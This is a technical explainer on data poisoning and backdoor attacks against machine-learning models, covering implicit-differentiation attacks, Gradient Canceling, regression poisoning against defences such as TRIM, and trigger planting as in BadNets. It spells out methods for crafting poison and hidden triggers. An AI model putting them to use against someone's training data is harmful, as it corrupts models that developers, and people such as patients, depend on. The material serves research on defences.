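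- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Its inverse converts a push into a movement. Parameters move easily in directions where the loss is nearly flat and hardly at all where it is steep.

The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the gradient.

We can check the formula on the model from the first section, which predicts one price for every house. Its training loss is the sum of (θ − yᵢ)² over ten sales, one of which has the false price δ. The second derivative with respect to θ is 20 and the mixed derivative is −2, so the formula gives dθ\*/dδ = 2/20 = 1/10. This is correct because θ\* is the average of the ten prices. With 1,000 sales, the second derivative is 2,000 and the effect of the false price shrinks to 1/1,000.

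The same dilution affects other models, because H adds up the curvature from all training examples while J comes from the poisoned one alone. This is one reason not to extrapolate from a training set of 100, but probably not the only one. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the 2012 attack on MNIST images of 1s and 7s with larger training sets, always adding three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The attack still became weaker as the training set grew, probably because 100 images are too few to determine the 784 weights of a linear classifier. The training loss is then almost flat in many directions, apart from the complexity penalty, and a single example can move the boundary a long way along them.

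### From convex models to neural networks

In 2017, Koh and Liang applied essentially the same formula in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates how a model's parameters would change if one training example changed slightly. They froze all the layers of a deep network except the last and attacked that layer as a logistic classifier. This keeps the problem convex, so every minimum of the training loss is a global one. Later work found influence functions to be inaccurate for full neural networks.

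The size of the Hessian, H, is another obstacle. For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A small convolutional network (CNN), a type of neural network designed for images, may have 450,000 parameters. Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and fill some 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. An attacker can avoid building the matrix by solving Hu = v for u with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of H with a vector. The attacker can estimate each product by comparing the gradients at two nearby parameter settings. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum almost exactly, but people usually stop training neural networks earlier.

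Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, dropped that assumption. They treated training as a fixed number T of gradient descent steps, each of which depends on the poisoned example. The method starts from the final parameters and the gradient v, then works backwards, using the chain rule to add up the effect of x_c through each step. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the method recovers them by running gradient descent in reverse, adding back what each step subtracted. Between 60 and 200 steps were enough in most experiments.

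The first tests of the attack targeted spam and ransomware classifiers, with 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned ones. On the spam data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training set. The error of a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units reached 25%. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits with 1,000 training images, adding 60 poisoned images nearly doubled the error. In another test, a training set with less than 4% poisoned images raised the error on the digit 8 from about 20% to 50%, mostly by causing the model to classify 8s as 3s.

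Poisoning had a much weaker effect on a CNN. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten optimised images to 1,000 clean images of three digits, the CNN's error rose slightly but not significantly. The same number of poisoned images in the same data raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. They present the CNN attack as a proof of concept, and ten images are too few to show that CNNs are robust.

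Lu and colleagues tested larger attacks in 2022. Earlier methods optimised poisoned examples one at a time, so the computation grew with the number of examples. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second neural network that takes clean images with their labels and outputs altered images with the same labels. Their method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates between improving this network and updating the victim classifier. It uses the implicit-differentiation formula with conjugate gradients to account for how the victim changes in response to the poison. The victim then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together.

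Lu and colleagues used 42,000 clean MNIST images for training and allowed 1,260 poisoned ones, or three per 100 clean images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. The middle row is for a three-layer fully connected network.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
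| Fully connected network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| CNN | 99.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |

The back-gradient attack on the CNN took 2,153 hours of computing, almost three months, and lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. TGDA took 75 hours. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a CNN from 69.44% to 65.15% and that of ResNet-18, a much deeper network, from 94.95% to 89.41%.

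All these attacks were designed against the model the victim used. An attack designed against a different model, called a surrogate, can lose most of its effect. Poison that Lu and colleagues designed against logistic regression lowered the CNN's accuracy by only 0.27 points, while poison designed against the CNN lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the poison made for it. In earlier tests by Muñoz-González and colleagues, however, poison designed against linear models transferred fairly well to a small neural network on spam and malware data, while poison designed against neural networks did little to linear models. An attacker therefore cannot assume that a more complex surrogate is always better.

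### Choosing the bad model first

Another group of attacks avoids having to predict how retraining will change the victim's model. The attacker first chooses model parameters that classify poorly, then looks for poisoned examples that make training produce those parameters.

Some attackers simplified the bilevel problem by maximising the loss on the training set, poison included, instead of the loss on clean validation data. This problem is much easier to solve because the victim minimises the same loss. But the attacker can then raise the loss merely by adding examples that are hard to fit, while the model still classifies clean inputs correctly. When Lu and colleagues used this kind of attack on their MNIST CNN, its accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%. To prevent such failures, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang proposed requiring the poison to have a low loss under a chosen bad model, which they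 obtained by training on data with many flipped labels.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for this approach on convex models in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. Their attack adds poisoned examples one at a time, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the number in advance. The distance between the model the victim learns and the attacker's target shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of poisoned examples, so halving the distance takes about four times as many examples. This guarantee covers only targets that poisoning can produce. They also proved a lower bound on the number of examples any attack needs to reach a given target.

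Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied which target parameters poisoning can reach. They had seen that editing a model's parameters directly did much more harm than poisoning its training data. The TGDA poisoning attack changed the parameters of the MNIST CNN by 74% of their overall size and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. A direct edit limited to 50% lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, so the size of the change was not what limited poisoning.

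Their analysis starts from the condition that training can stop only where the gradients balance. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples per clean example. Training can end at the target parameters w only if

(average clean gradient at w) + ε · (average poison gradient at w) = 0

Logistic regression with two classes shows what this requires. Write s for an example's score under the target model multiplied by its label, so that s is positive when the target classifies the example correctly. Taking the dot product of both sides with w turns each example's gradient into a single number,

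−s/(1 + eˢ)

Clean examples that the target misclassifies contribute positive numbers. Poisoned examples have to cancel them with negative ones, but this expression never falls below −0.278, its value at s ≈ 1.28. If the target classifies a poisoned example very confidently, the example's gradient almost vanishes. If s is near zero, the product with w is small. So if the clean examples contribute G on average, the attacker needs

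ε ≥ G/0.278 ≈ 3.6 G

Below this threshold, no choice of poisoned examples can make training produce w. Lu and colleagues proved that for logistic regression, reaching the threshold is also enough to produce w if inputs can take any value. They confirmed this on a toy dataset, where accuracy fell from 100% to 0% once the amount of poison crossed the threshold. Squared-error regression has no such threshold, so even a tiny fraction of poison can in principle produce any target.

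The threshold depends on the target's parameters, so two targets with the same accuracy can have different thresholds. If a target gives every clean example a score of s = −2, each contributes 1.76, and the attacker needs about 6.3 poisoned examples per clean one. Dividing all the weights by ten leaves every decision unchanged, so the new target is wrong just as often. But s is now −0.2, so each clean example contributes only 0.11, and about 0.39 poisoned examples per clean one are enough. With the smaller weights, however, a poisoned input must be ten times as large to reach s = 1.28. Limits on input size, such as the fixed range of pixel values, therefore restrict the attacker's options.

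### How much accuracy the stronger attack removes

Lu and colleagues used the balance condition to build an attack called Gradient Canceling. It computes the gradient on the clean data at the target parameters once, then adjusts the poisoned inputs until their gradient cancels it as nearly as possible, without retraining the victim model. They obtained the target parameters by directly editing those of clean models.

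The table compares it with TGDA. Each entry is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 3, 10 or 100 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones (2.9%, 9.1% or 50% of all examples). TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Dataset and model | TGDA: 3 | TGDA: 10 | TGDA: 100 | Gradient Canceling: 3 | Gradient Canceling: 10 | Gradient Canceling: 100 |
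|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, CNN | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

With the smallest amount of poison, the new attack did two to nine times as much damage. The losses measured a year earlier were therefore small partly because the attack used then was far from optimal.

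These figures are for attacks in which poisoned inputs may leave the range of the clean data, which for images can mean pixel values that no ordinary image file can store. When Lu and colleagues clipped the MNIST poison to the clean range, the drop in accuracy from three poisoned examples per 100 shrank from about 23 to 11.28 points for logistic regression, from 9.55 to 5.87 for the CNN, and from 6.10 to 3.25 for the fully connected network. The clipped figures are a better guide to what someone could do by submitting images.

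The plateaus at high poison levels do not show a limit on poisoning either. The target for ResNet-18 was only 21.69 points less accurate than the clean model, so an attack that reproduced it perfectly could not be expected to do much more harm than that. The target for logistic regression was almost 71 points less accurate because Lu and colleagues allowed a larger edit for that model. Comparing the first two rows therefore exaggerates how much more robust the CNN is.

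For ResNet-18, the reported threshold was 1.29 poisoned examples per clean one, yet 0.03 per clean one caused more than half of the target's loss of accuracy. An attacker who cannot reach a target model may still get near it or reach a different bad model. Lu and colleagues calculated their reported thresholds with the two-class formula because it predicted the experiments better. The bound they proved for ten classes is about four times lower, and for neural networks, meeting it is necessary but may not be enough to reach the target.

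Some recent studies use weaker attacks. Khan and Abusaqer used random label flipping in 2026 as a simple, reproducible baseline. Their logistic regression on MNIST lost about seven points of accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped. Gradient Canceling with clipped pixels lowered the accuracy of Lu and colleagues' model by more than 11 points with less than 3% poison, although the two training sets differed in size. In 2025, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi used gradients only to choose which labels to flip. Neither they nor Khan and Abusaqer tested optimised inputs on a large network.

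### Why large networks lose little

A flexible network can often fit the poisoned examples without changing its answers elsewhere. A linear classifier has one flat boundary per pair of classes, so shifting it to fit a poisoned point also moves it for many clean inputs. Lu and colleagues found evidence for this difference when they added as many mislabelled images as clean ones, and a fully connected network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and a CNN 0.07. This also makes attacks that get their target model from flipped labels less effective, because that model is barely worse than one trained on clean data.

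The effect of the poison is also harder to predict, because the loss of a neural network has many minima and the attacker computes the effect near one of them. When the victim trains from scratch, the same poison may have a different effect. Gradient Canceling has this problem too, because a zero gradient at the target does not guarantee that training will reach it.

Size alone does not protect a network. With TGDA, ResNet-18 lost more points on CIFAR-10 than the smaller CNN did, and both lost more than any network tested on MNIST. Lu and colleagues suggest that some datasets are easier to poison than others, and proofs about simpler models support this. Whether a loss counts as small depends on the measure. ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points of accuracy, but its error rate more than doubled, from 5.05% to 10.59%.

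Attacks on deep networks have not done as much damage relative to the amount of poison as the 2012 attack, in which roughly 1% poison raised the error by ten points or more. TGDA lowered accuracy by at most about twice the poison fraction. Gradient Canceling lowered it by between four and five times the fraction on the two ResNets at the lowest poison level, but with unrestricted pixel values and full knowledge of the model and its clean training data.

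### Unlearnable examples

Accuracy collapses when the attacker can perturb the whole training set. Researchers call the perturbed images unlearnable examples. The "attacker" they usually have in mind is a data owner who wants to publish photographs without letting others train useful models on them.

In the version by Huang and colleagues (2021), the owner adds faint noise to each image, chosen to make the training loss as low as possible. A network that can tell a cat from a dog by the noise learns little about what either looks like, so it fails on test images, which carry no noise. Minimizing the training loss sets this method apart from ordinary attacks, which search for poison that raises the error on clean data.

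Lu and colleagues measured its effect on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 while varying the share of perturbed images.

| Share of training images perturbed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 94.95 | 94.38 | 93.10 | 91.90 | 86.85 | 19.93 |

Perturbing 80% of the images lowered accuracy by about eight points, and perturbing the remaining 20% lowered it by another 67. The shortcut does not work on clean images, so the network must learn real features to classify them, and those features also work on the test set. Some of the eight-point loss probably comes from having fewer useful images.

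An attacker who can only add examples cannot create the conditions in the last column, because the original clean images remain in the training set. When Lu and colleagues used the same noise as ordinary poison, with three perturbed images per 100 clean ones, ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points of accuracy. The 20% accuracy and the 5-point loss from TGDA thus come from attackers with different powers, and the 20% figure is almost useless for predicting the damage from an attacker who controls a small part of a dataset.

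The method also gives the data owner only fragile protection, because anyone who trains on the protected photographs together with enough unprotected ones can still obtain an accurate model. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2022) criticises such protection for giving its users a false sense of security.

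## What changes when the model predicts a number?

A classifier's training labels can be wrong in only a few ways, but a false number in a regression dataset can be wrong by any amount. Training on squared error gives large errors great weight, so a single point can reverse the slope of a fitted line. In the worst reported case, poisoning multiplied a linear model's mean squared error (MSE) by more than 150. Defences that discard the worst-fitting points can undo nearly all of this damage, but they often fail when the attacker keeps the poisoned points close to the clean data.

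### Leverage

The number that a regression model learns to predict is its response. The effect of a false response on the fitted line depends on where its input lies as well as on its size. The simplest case is a line through the origin, which predicts βx for an input x. Training on squared error gives the slope

β = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

Suppose the clean data are ten points at (1, 1) and ten at (−1, −1). The sums of xy and x² are both 20, so the least-squares line through the origin has slope 1 and fits perfectly. An attacker who adds one point at (5, −5) changes the slope to (20 − 25)/(20 + 25) = −5/45, or −0.11, so the model predicts the wrong sign for every clean point. Adding a point at (1, −1) instead lowers the slope only to 19/21, or 0.90. The point at (5, −5) raises the MSE on the clean data from 0 to 1.23, while the point at (1, −1) raises it to 0.009, although each is one point in 21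 and lies on the same false line, y = −x.

The formula for the new slope can be rearranged to show why. If the attacker adds the point (x_c, y_c),

new slope = (1 − h) · old slope + h · (y_c/x_c), where h = x_c²/(Σ xᵢ² + x_c²)

and the sum runs over the clean points. Statisticians call h the leverage of the added point. It is 0.56 for the point at x = 5 and 0.05 for the point at x = 1. Because leverage depends on the square of x, one point at x = 5 counts as much as 25 points at x = 1.

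Limits on feature values therefore help. If the developer rejects inputs outside the range from −1 to 1, the attacker needs 25 points at (1, −1) to bring the slope down to −0.11. But the developer must also limit response values, since a single point at (1, −22.3) would have the same effect.

### Attacks on linear regression

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues made the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression. They scaled all features and responses to lie between 0 and 1 and confined the poison to the same range, which rules out extreme points such as (5, −5). Their optimisation attack uses the implicit differentiation described in the previous section, but it can adjust the response as well as the input. Earlier attacks on classifiers fixed the false label and adjusted only the input.

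For ordinary least squares, the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoned response y_c is

(2/n) · (f(x_c) − f₀(x_c))

where f is the poisoned model, f₀ the clean one and n the number of clean examples. If the poisoned line already lies above the clean line at x_c, raising y_c does more harm, and if it lies below, lowering y_c does. The response therefore keeps moving away from the clean line until it reaches the end of the permitted range.

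This suggested a much faster attack, StatP, which needs only the mean and covariance of the training data and the ability to query the model:

- Draw random points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
- Round each feature to 0 or 1, where leverage tends to be high.
- Ask the model for its prediction at each point, and set the response to the opposite end of the range.

Jagielski and colleagues tested both attacks on models that predicted patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on a peer-to-peer lender's loans, and house prices. Poisoned data made up 4 to 20% of the training set. The optimisation attack was usually stronger, but it took about six minutes on the house data, while StatP took about a tenth of a second.

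The best optimisation attack raised the MSE to up to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. On the house data, it raised the MSE of LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to 0.369. This is worse than a constant guess, since a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an MSE of at most 0.25 on this scale. The large ratios depend partly on how well the clean model fits. The attacks did less well on the loan data, where the relationship is not linear and the clean error was already high. With 20% poison on that data, the best optimisation attack on LASSO reached an MSE of 0.038, compared with 0.027 for an attack adapted from classification.

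Jagielski and colleagues also reported how much the predicted dose changed for individual warfarin patients. With 20% poison, LASSO's predicted dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients, by at least 139% for half of them and by at least 359% for one in ten. Unless the model predicted negative doses, changes above 100% must be increases, so the predicted dose more than doubled for at least half the patients. With 8% poison, it still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. Errors this large would be hard to miss in a clinic, which limits how long such an attack could go unnoticed.

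The attacker did not need the real training data. Poison designed on a substitute dataset usually did about as much harm as poison designed on the real one, although on the house data the MSE it produced ranged from about half to almost twice that of the attack using the real data.

### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM. The defender tells it how many of the N training points are poisoned, p, which leaves n = N − p clean ones. It then works as follows:

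1. Pick n of the N points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every point, which is the difference between its response and the model's prediction.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to these.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

With the 20 clean points from the example above and the poisoned point at (5, −5), TRIM may start from a random subset that includes the poisoned point and leaves out one clean point. The first slope is then −6/44, or about −0.14. The clean points have residuals of about 1.1 and the poisoned point has a residual of 4.3, so TRIM discards the poisoned point, refits and recovers the slope of 1.

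With the poison at (40, −40) instead, the first slope is −0.98. The poisoned point's residual is then only 0.9, while those of the clean points are 2.0, so TRIM keeps the poison, discards a clean point and stops at the wrong slope. It succeeds only if the random start leaves out the poison, which has a probability of 1 in 21. A limit on feature values would prevent this failure, so it helps TRIM as well as the undefended model.

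The guarantee for TRIM concerns the best possible choice of n points, which the procedure may not find. For ordinary least squares the argument is short. Let L be the MSE of the clean model on the n clean points. Keeping exactly those points would give a total squared error of nL, so the best choice has a total of at most nL. It contains at most p poisoned points and therefore at least n − p clean ones. The MSE on these clean points is at most

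nL/(n − p) = L/(1 − α), where α = p/n

With one poisoned point for every five clean ones, the bound is 1.25 L. If poison makes up 20% of the whole set, α is 0.25 and the bound is 1.33 L. The bound holds for any poison, but it doesn't cover the clean points that the best choice leaves out. If those points are unusual patients or houses, the model may predict badly for similar cases.

In the experiments, TRIM brought the MSE below the unpoisoned model's or to within 1% of it, and took 0.02 seconds on the house data. Older methods did much worse. For ridge regression, another penalised linear model, the attack on the house data made the MSE 60 times as large. RANSAC, which fits models to random samples and rejects those that leave too many outliers, reduced this factor to 4.7. Huber regression made the MSE more than three times as large as it was with no defence.

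### Older robust methods

TRIM is closely related to least trimmed squares, which statisticians have used since the 1980s. That method finds the line with the smallest total squared error on a fixed number of points and leaves out the rest. Finding the best set of points is hard in general, but according to *RobustLDS* (2026), researchers proved in 2015 that a version based on gradient descent quickly approaches the true parameters if the corruption is bounded and the features meet certain regularity conditions.

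Huber regression keeps every point but limits its pull on the slope. The loss is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so a point's pull stops growing once its residual passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the point at (5, −5) lowers the slope in the example only to 0.75. But the maximum pull is still proportional to x. The point at (40, −40) has a maximum pull of 40, compared with 20 for the 20 clean points combined, so the slope falls to −0.99. Huber regression therefore protects against false responses much better than against high leverage.

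Two studies disagree about how well Huber regression resists poisoning, perhaps because their attacks treat features differently. The optimisation attack of Jagielski and colleagues can move features to the edge of their range. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) used realistic features and changed only the responses, and its attack barely affected Huber regression.

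### When the defender has to guess the amount of poison

Flip, an attack by Müller and colleagues, requires no access to the model or its training data. The attacker needs a smaller set of similar records and a range of plausible responses. For each record, the attacker measures the distance from the true response to the further end of the range. The attacker then picks the records with the greatest distances and changes each response to the end further from it, leaving the features unchanged.

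Müller and colleagues tested Flip on 26 datasets and seven types of model, including neural networks. With 4% poison, the MSE of most models doubled. StatP failed against the nonlinear models. With 10% poison, it raised a neural network's MSE only from 0.051 to 0.055. StatP puts its points in corners of the feature space where real data are rare, so a flexible model can fit them without changing its predictions elsewhere. Flip's points lie among the clean data and conflict with them.

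They also used the warfarin data, to which 59 contributors had supplied an average of 1.7% each, so one contributor could plausibly supply 2% poison. This raised the mean absolute error of the median model from 8.49 to 11.07 and reduced the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one by about a fifth. These changes are much smaller than those Jagielski and colleagues measured with 20% poison, but also harder to notice.

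Their main objection to TRIM is that the defender does not know p. They put 4% poison into the three datasets from the 2018 study and ran TRIM with estimates from 0 to 10%. The test error was lowest when the estimate was correct. If the estimate was too low, poison remained in the data, and if it was too high, TRIM also removed clean points that the model needed. The reported 1% therefore holds for a defender who knows p, which real defenders rarely do.

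A variant of TRIM called iTrim estimates the fraction of the data that is poisoned. It runs TRIM with a series of increasing estimates and records the training loss each time. The loss falls steeply while TRIM is still removing poison, and iTrim chooses the estimate at which it levels off. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, this brought the median error back to 8.51. But the method needs a visible bend in the loss curve. The Flip attack produces one because its responses lie at the ends of the range, and an attacker who used less extreme values could make the bend much fainter.

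### Poison that fits the data

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built such an attack. Their attacker maximises a weighted difference between the damage to the model and the risk of detection. Let σ be the typical size of a clean residual. For a single poisoned point with residual r from the clean model, the risk is proportional to

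(r − σ)² · (r + σ)²

This is zero when the point lies exactly σ above or below the clean model's prediction, where many unpoisoned points also lie. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the victim uses.

On four datasets, they tested three defences: TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for points with unusual gradients. When the attacker cared mostly about stealth, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence, because they removed or discounted honest points while the poison stayed in. Even against attacks made without regard for stealth, some defences helped only when the poison fraction was low, for instance below 15%. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at about 24% poison, although it was given the exact number of them. The poison had probably moved the model so far that clean points had larger residuals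 than poisoned ones, as happened with the point at (40, −40).

A poisoned point does less harm if it has to stay close to the clean data to avoid detection. Suppose poison makes up 20% of the data, has the same spread of features as the clean data and always lies σ above the clean line. The fitted line rises by 0.2σ, which increases the MSE by only 4% of σ². An attacker can do more damage by placing the points where they tilt the line, but still needs many of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that poisoning many points is realistic when the data come from sensors, because many devices from the same supplier share the same vulnerability, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise more with little extra effort.

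Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a response and its uncertainty. It rejects points outside a band around the prediction. Poisoned points that don't fit the clean data raise the estimated noise and widen the band, so BayesClean discards fewer clean points than a defence that must remove a fixed number. It doesn't need an estimate of the poison fraction or a set of trusted data. It did better than most alternatives once poison exceeded 20 to 30% of the data, and about as well with small amounts of aggressive poison. They did not design an attack specifically against BayesClean.

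### Modern guarantees

Theorists have found regression methods with stronger guarantees than TRIM's, but the guarantees require assumptions about the clean data. In *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who may replace a fraction ε of the examples, both features and responses, with arbitrary values. The clean features follow a d-dimensional normal distribution, and σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in the responses. They measure error as the typical distance between the learned model's predictions and the true model's.

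The smallest error that any method can guarantee here is proportional to σε. A stealthy attacker who shifts the line by 0.2σ with 20% poison therefore does roughly as much harm as the best possible defence would have to allow. The known method that achieves this minimum error takes exponential time. Polynomial-time methods come within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, but the number of examples they need grows with d².

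Faster methods need only a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but their error is larger, at about σ√(εκ). The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the features over all directions. With 1% poison and κ = 1, the error is about 0.1σ instead of 0.01σ, ignoring constants. These methods also require εκ to be small. Adil and colleagues give a new algorithm of this kind and evidence that efficient methods cannot do much better without more data. A developer with 1,000 features may therefore have too few examples to guarantee the smaller error.

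An attacker who can change only responses has less power than one who can also change features, because they can't alter any point's leverage. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved that this limit makes a more accurate estimate possible, but they also gave evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the improvement.

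### Database indexes and forecasts

Some recent attacks exploit features of a particular application. A learned index, for example, uses regression to predict where a key, such as a customer number, is stored in a sorted list, then searches nearby for the exact position. The response is the key's rank in the list, so an attacker who inserts one key also raises the response of every clean point with a larger key by one.

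Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, proved that the most harmful single key always lies directly next to a legitimate one. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, it is 12, which raises the MSE from 0.13 to 0.30. The larger error slows searches but does not make their results wrong. When two keys are added, choosing the best one at each step gives 12 and 10, with an MSE of 0.56, but the best pair is 37 and 38, with an MSE of 0.60. Across 3,000 test cases, the MSE from the step-by-step attack came close to a proven upper limit, which was on average only 3% higher. All these keys lie between the smallest and largest legitimate ones, so a range check would not catch them.

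Regression models can also contain backdoors. Suppose one feature is 0 in every clean record, and the attacker adds a single record in which it is 1 and the response is 100 too high. Linear regression without a penalty on its weights fits this record exactly by giving the feature a weight of about 100, without changing its predictions for clean inputs. One such record is enough, however large the dataset. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) derives how regression weights align with a pattern shared by many poisoned records, though the theory does not extend to deep networks.

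Most recent work on backdoors in regression concerns time series. The attacker wants the forecast to take a certain shape, such as a steady rise, and success depends on how closely the forecast follows it. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the attacker poisons 3% of the time points in a traffic dataset and 30% of the variables at each of them. The trigger lasts four time steps and is meant to make the model predict a false pattern lasting seven. *BadTime* (2025) extends such attacks to forecasts 96 steps ahead, but its attacker also trains the model, which goes beyond data poisoning. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a training procedure meant to keep backdoors out of forecasting models.

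*Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes a competition that used models that forecast satellite telemetry. The organisers poisoned the models with 45 triggers, and participants had to reconstruct the triggers without seeing the poisoned data.

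## How does a hidden trigger get into a classifier, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A classifier learns a trigger because the poisoned examples make it a reliable sign of the attacker's target class. In the regression example above, one record with an otherwise unused feature was enough to plant a backdoor. Against a classifier, the attacker uses false labels instead of false numbers:

1. Choose a target class and a trigger that ordinary inputs rarely or never contain.
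2. Stamp the trigger on some training inputs from other classes and label them as the target class.
3. Let the victim train on the data as usual.
4. After training, stamp the trigger on any input that the model should assign to the target class.

The stamped examples may look very different from each other, but they all contain the trigger and carry the same label, so the model can easily fit them by relying on the trigger. This adds almost no error on the other training examples, which don't contain the trigger.

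An ordinary test measures accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so it can't show what the trigger does. Holding back part of the poisoned dataset for testing doesn't help either. The test examples that contain the trigger carry the attacker's labels, so the model's wrong answers on them count as correct.

### A trigger in logistic regression

In logistic regression with two classes, the model computes a score called the logit for each input. It turns the logit into a probability of class 1 with the logistic function

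s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Let class 1 be the attacker's target, and let t be a feature that is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If v is the weight of this feature and a is the logit from all the others, the full logit is

z = a + v·t

t is 0 on clean inputs, so even a very large v leaves every clean prediction unchanged. Suppose an input has a clean logit of −4, so the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.02. With v = 8, adding the trigger raises the logit to +4 and the probability to 0.98.

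To see how large v becomes, suppose that n of the N training examples are poisoned, that they all have the same a, and that the other weights stay fixed. The victim minimises the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)v². Clean examples have no influence on v because their t is 0. Each poisoned example pushes v up in proportion to s(−z), the probability that the model still gives to the input's true class. Training settles where this push balances the penalty:

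(n/N) · s(−z) = λv

With a = −4, the trigger brings the logit to zero when v = 4, which requires a poison fraction of 8λ. Reaching v = 8 requires about 445λ, because the gradient from the poisoned examples shrinks as the model assigns the target label a higher probability.

How the victim sets λ determines whether the attacker needs a certain fraction or a certain number of poisoned examples. If λ is fixed at 0.0001, reaching v = 4 takes a poison fraction of 0.08%, which is eight examples in 10,000 or 800 in a million. If λ is 1/N, N cancels and eight examples are enough for a training set of any size. This second case is common. Scikit-learn, the library that Khan and Abusaqer used, sums the losses by default instead of averaging them, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1/N.

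Without a penalty, v rises a little each time training processes a poisoned example, and it keeps growing for as long as training continues. The total rise depends on the number of poisoned examples if the victim makes a fixed number of passes through the data, but on the fraction of the data that is poisoned if the victim trains for a fixed number of steps with the same number of examples in each.

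Larger triggers need fewer poisoned examples. If a trigger covers k pixels, the classifier can spread v over k weights, which divides the penalty by k. In this simplified model, a nine-pixel square therefore needs a ninth as many poisoned examples as a single pixel.

Routine preprocessing can also help the attacker. For their linear models, Khan and Abusaqer standardised the pixels, which includes dividing each one by its standard deviation. If a pixel is dark in every clean image and bright in a small fraction n/N of the training set, its standard deviation is about √(n/N). The division therefore magnifies the trigger pixel more when the poison is rarer, so n/N drops out of the balance equation. This may be why the attack success rate was hardly lower with 5% poison than with 20%.

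A decision tree can isolate the trigger more cleanly than a linear model can. One split on a corner pixel can send all the stamped images down the same branch, whatever else they show. In a linear model, the trigger only adds a fixed amount to the score, so it may not change the classification of an image with a very low clean logit. This difference is consistent with the slightly higher attack success rates against the random forest in most of Khan and Abusaqer's tests.

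### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in neural networks. Their attacker trains the network for a customer and does not see the validation data the customer will use to check it. The attacker must use the customer's network architecture, so it can't attach a separate trigger detector, but it controls everything else about the training.

They still relied mainly on adding stamped images with false labels to the training set. In some cases, they also had to change the step size and the number of images per step before training converged, so an attacker who could only supply data might have failed.

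They first attacked a convolutional network that read MNIST digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom-right corner, which they had found to be dark in every clean image. The single-target attack aimed to make the network read stamped images of one digit as another digit of the attacker's choice. They tried all 90 pairs of digits with the one-pixel trigger. The network gave the attacker's label for at least 99.91% of stamped images. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. A rise of 0.17 points is 17 more errors in a test set of 10,000 images, which a customer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

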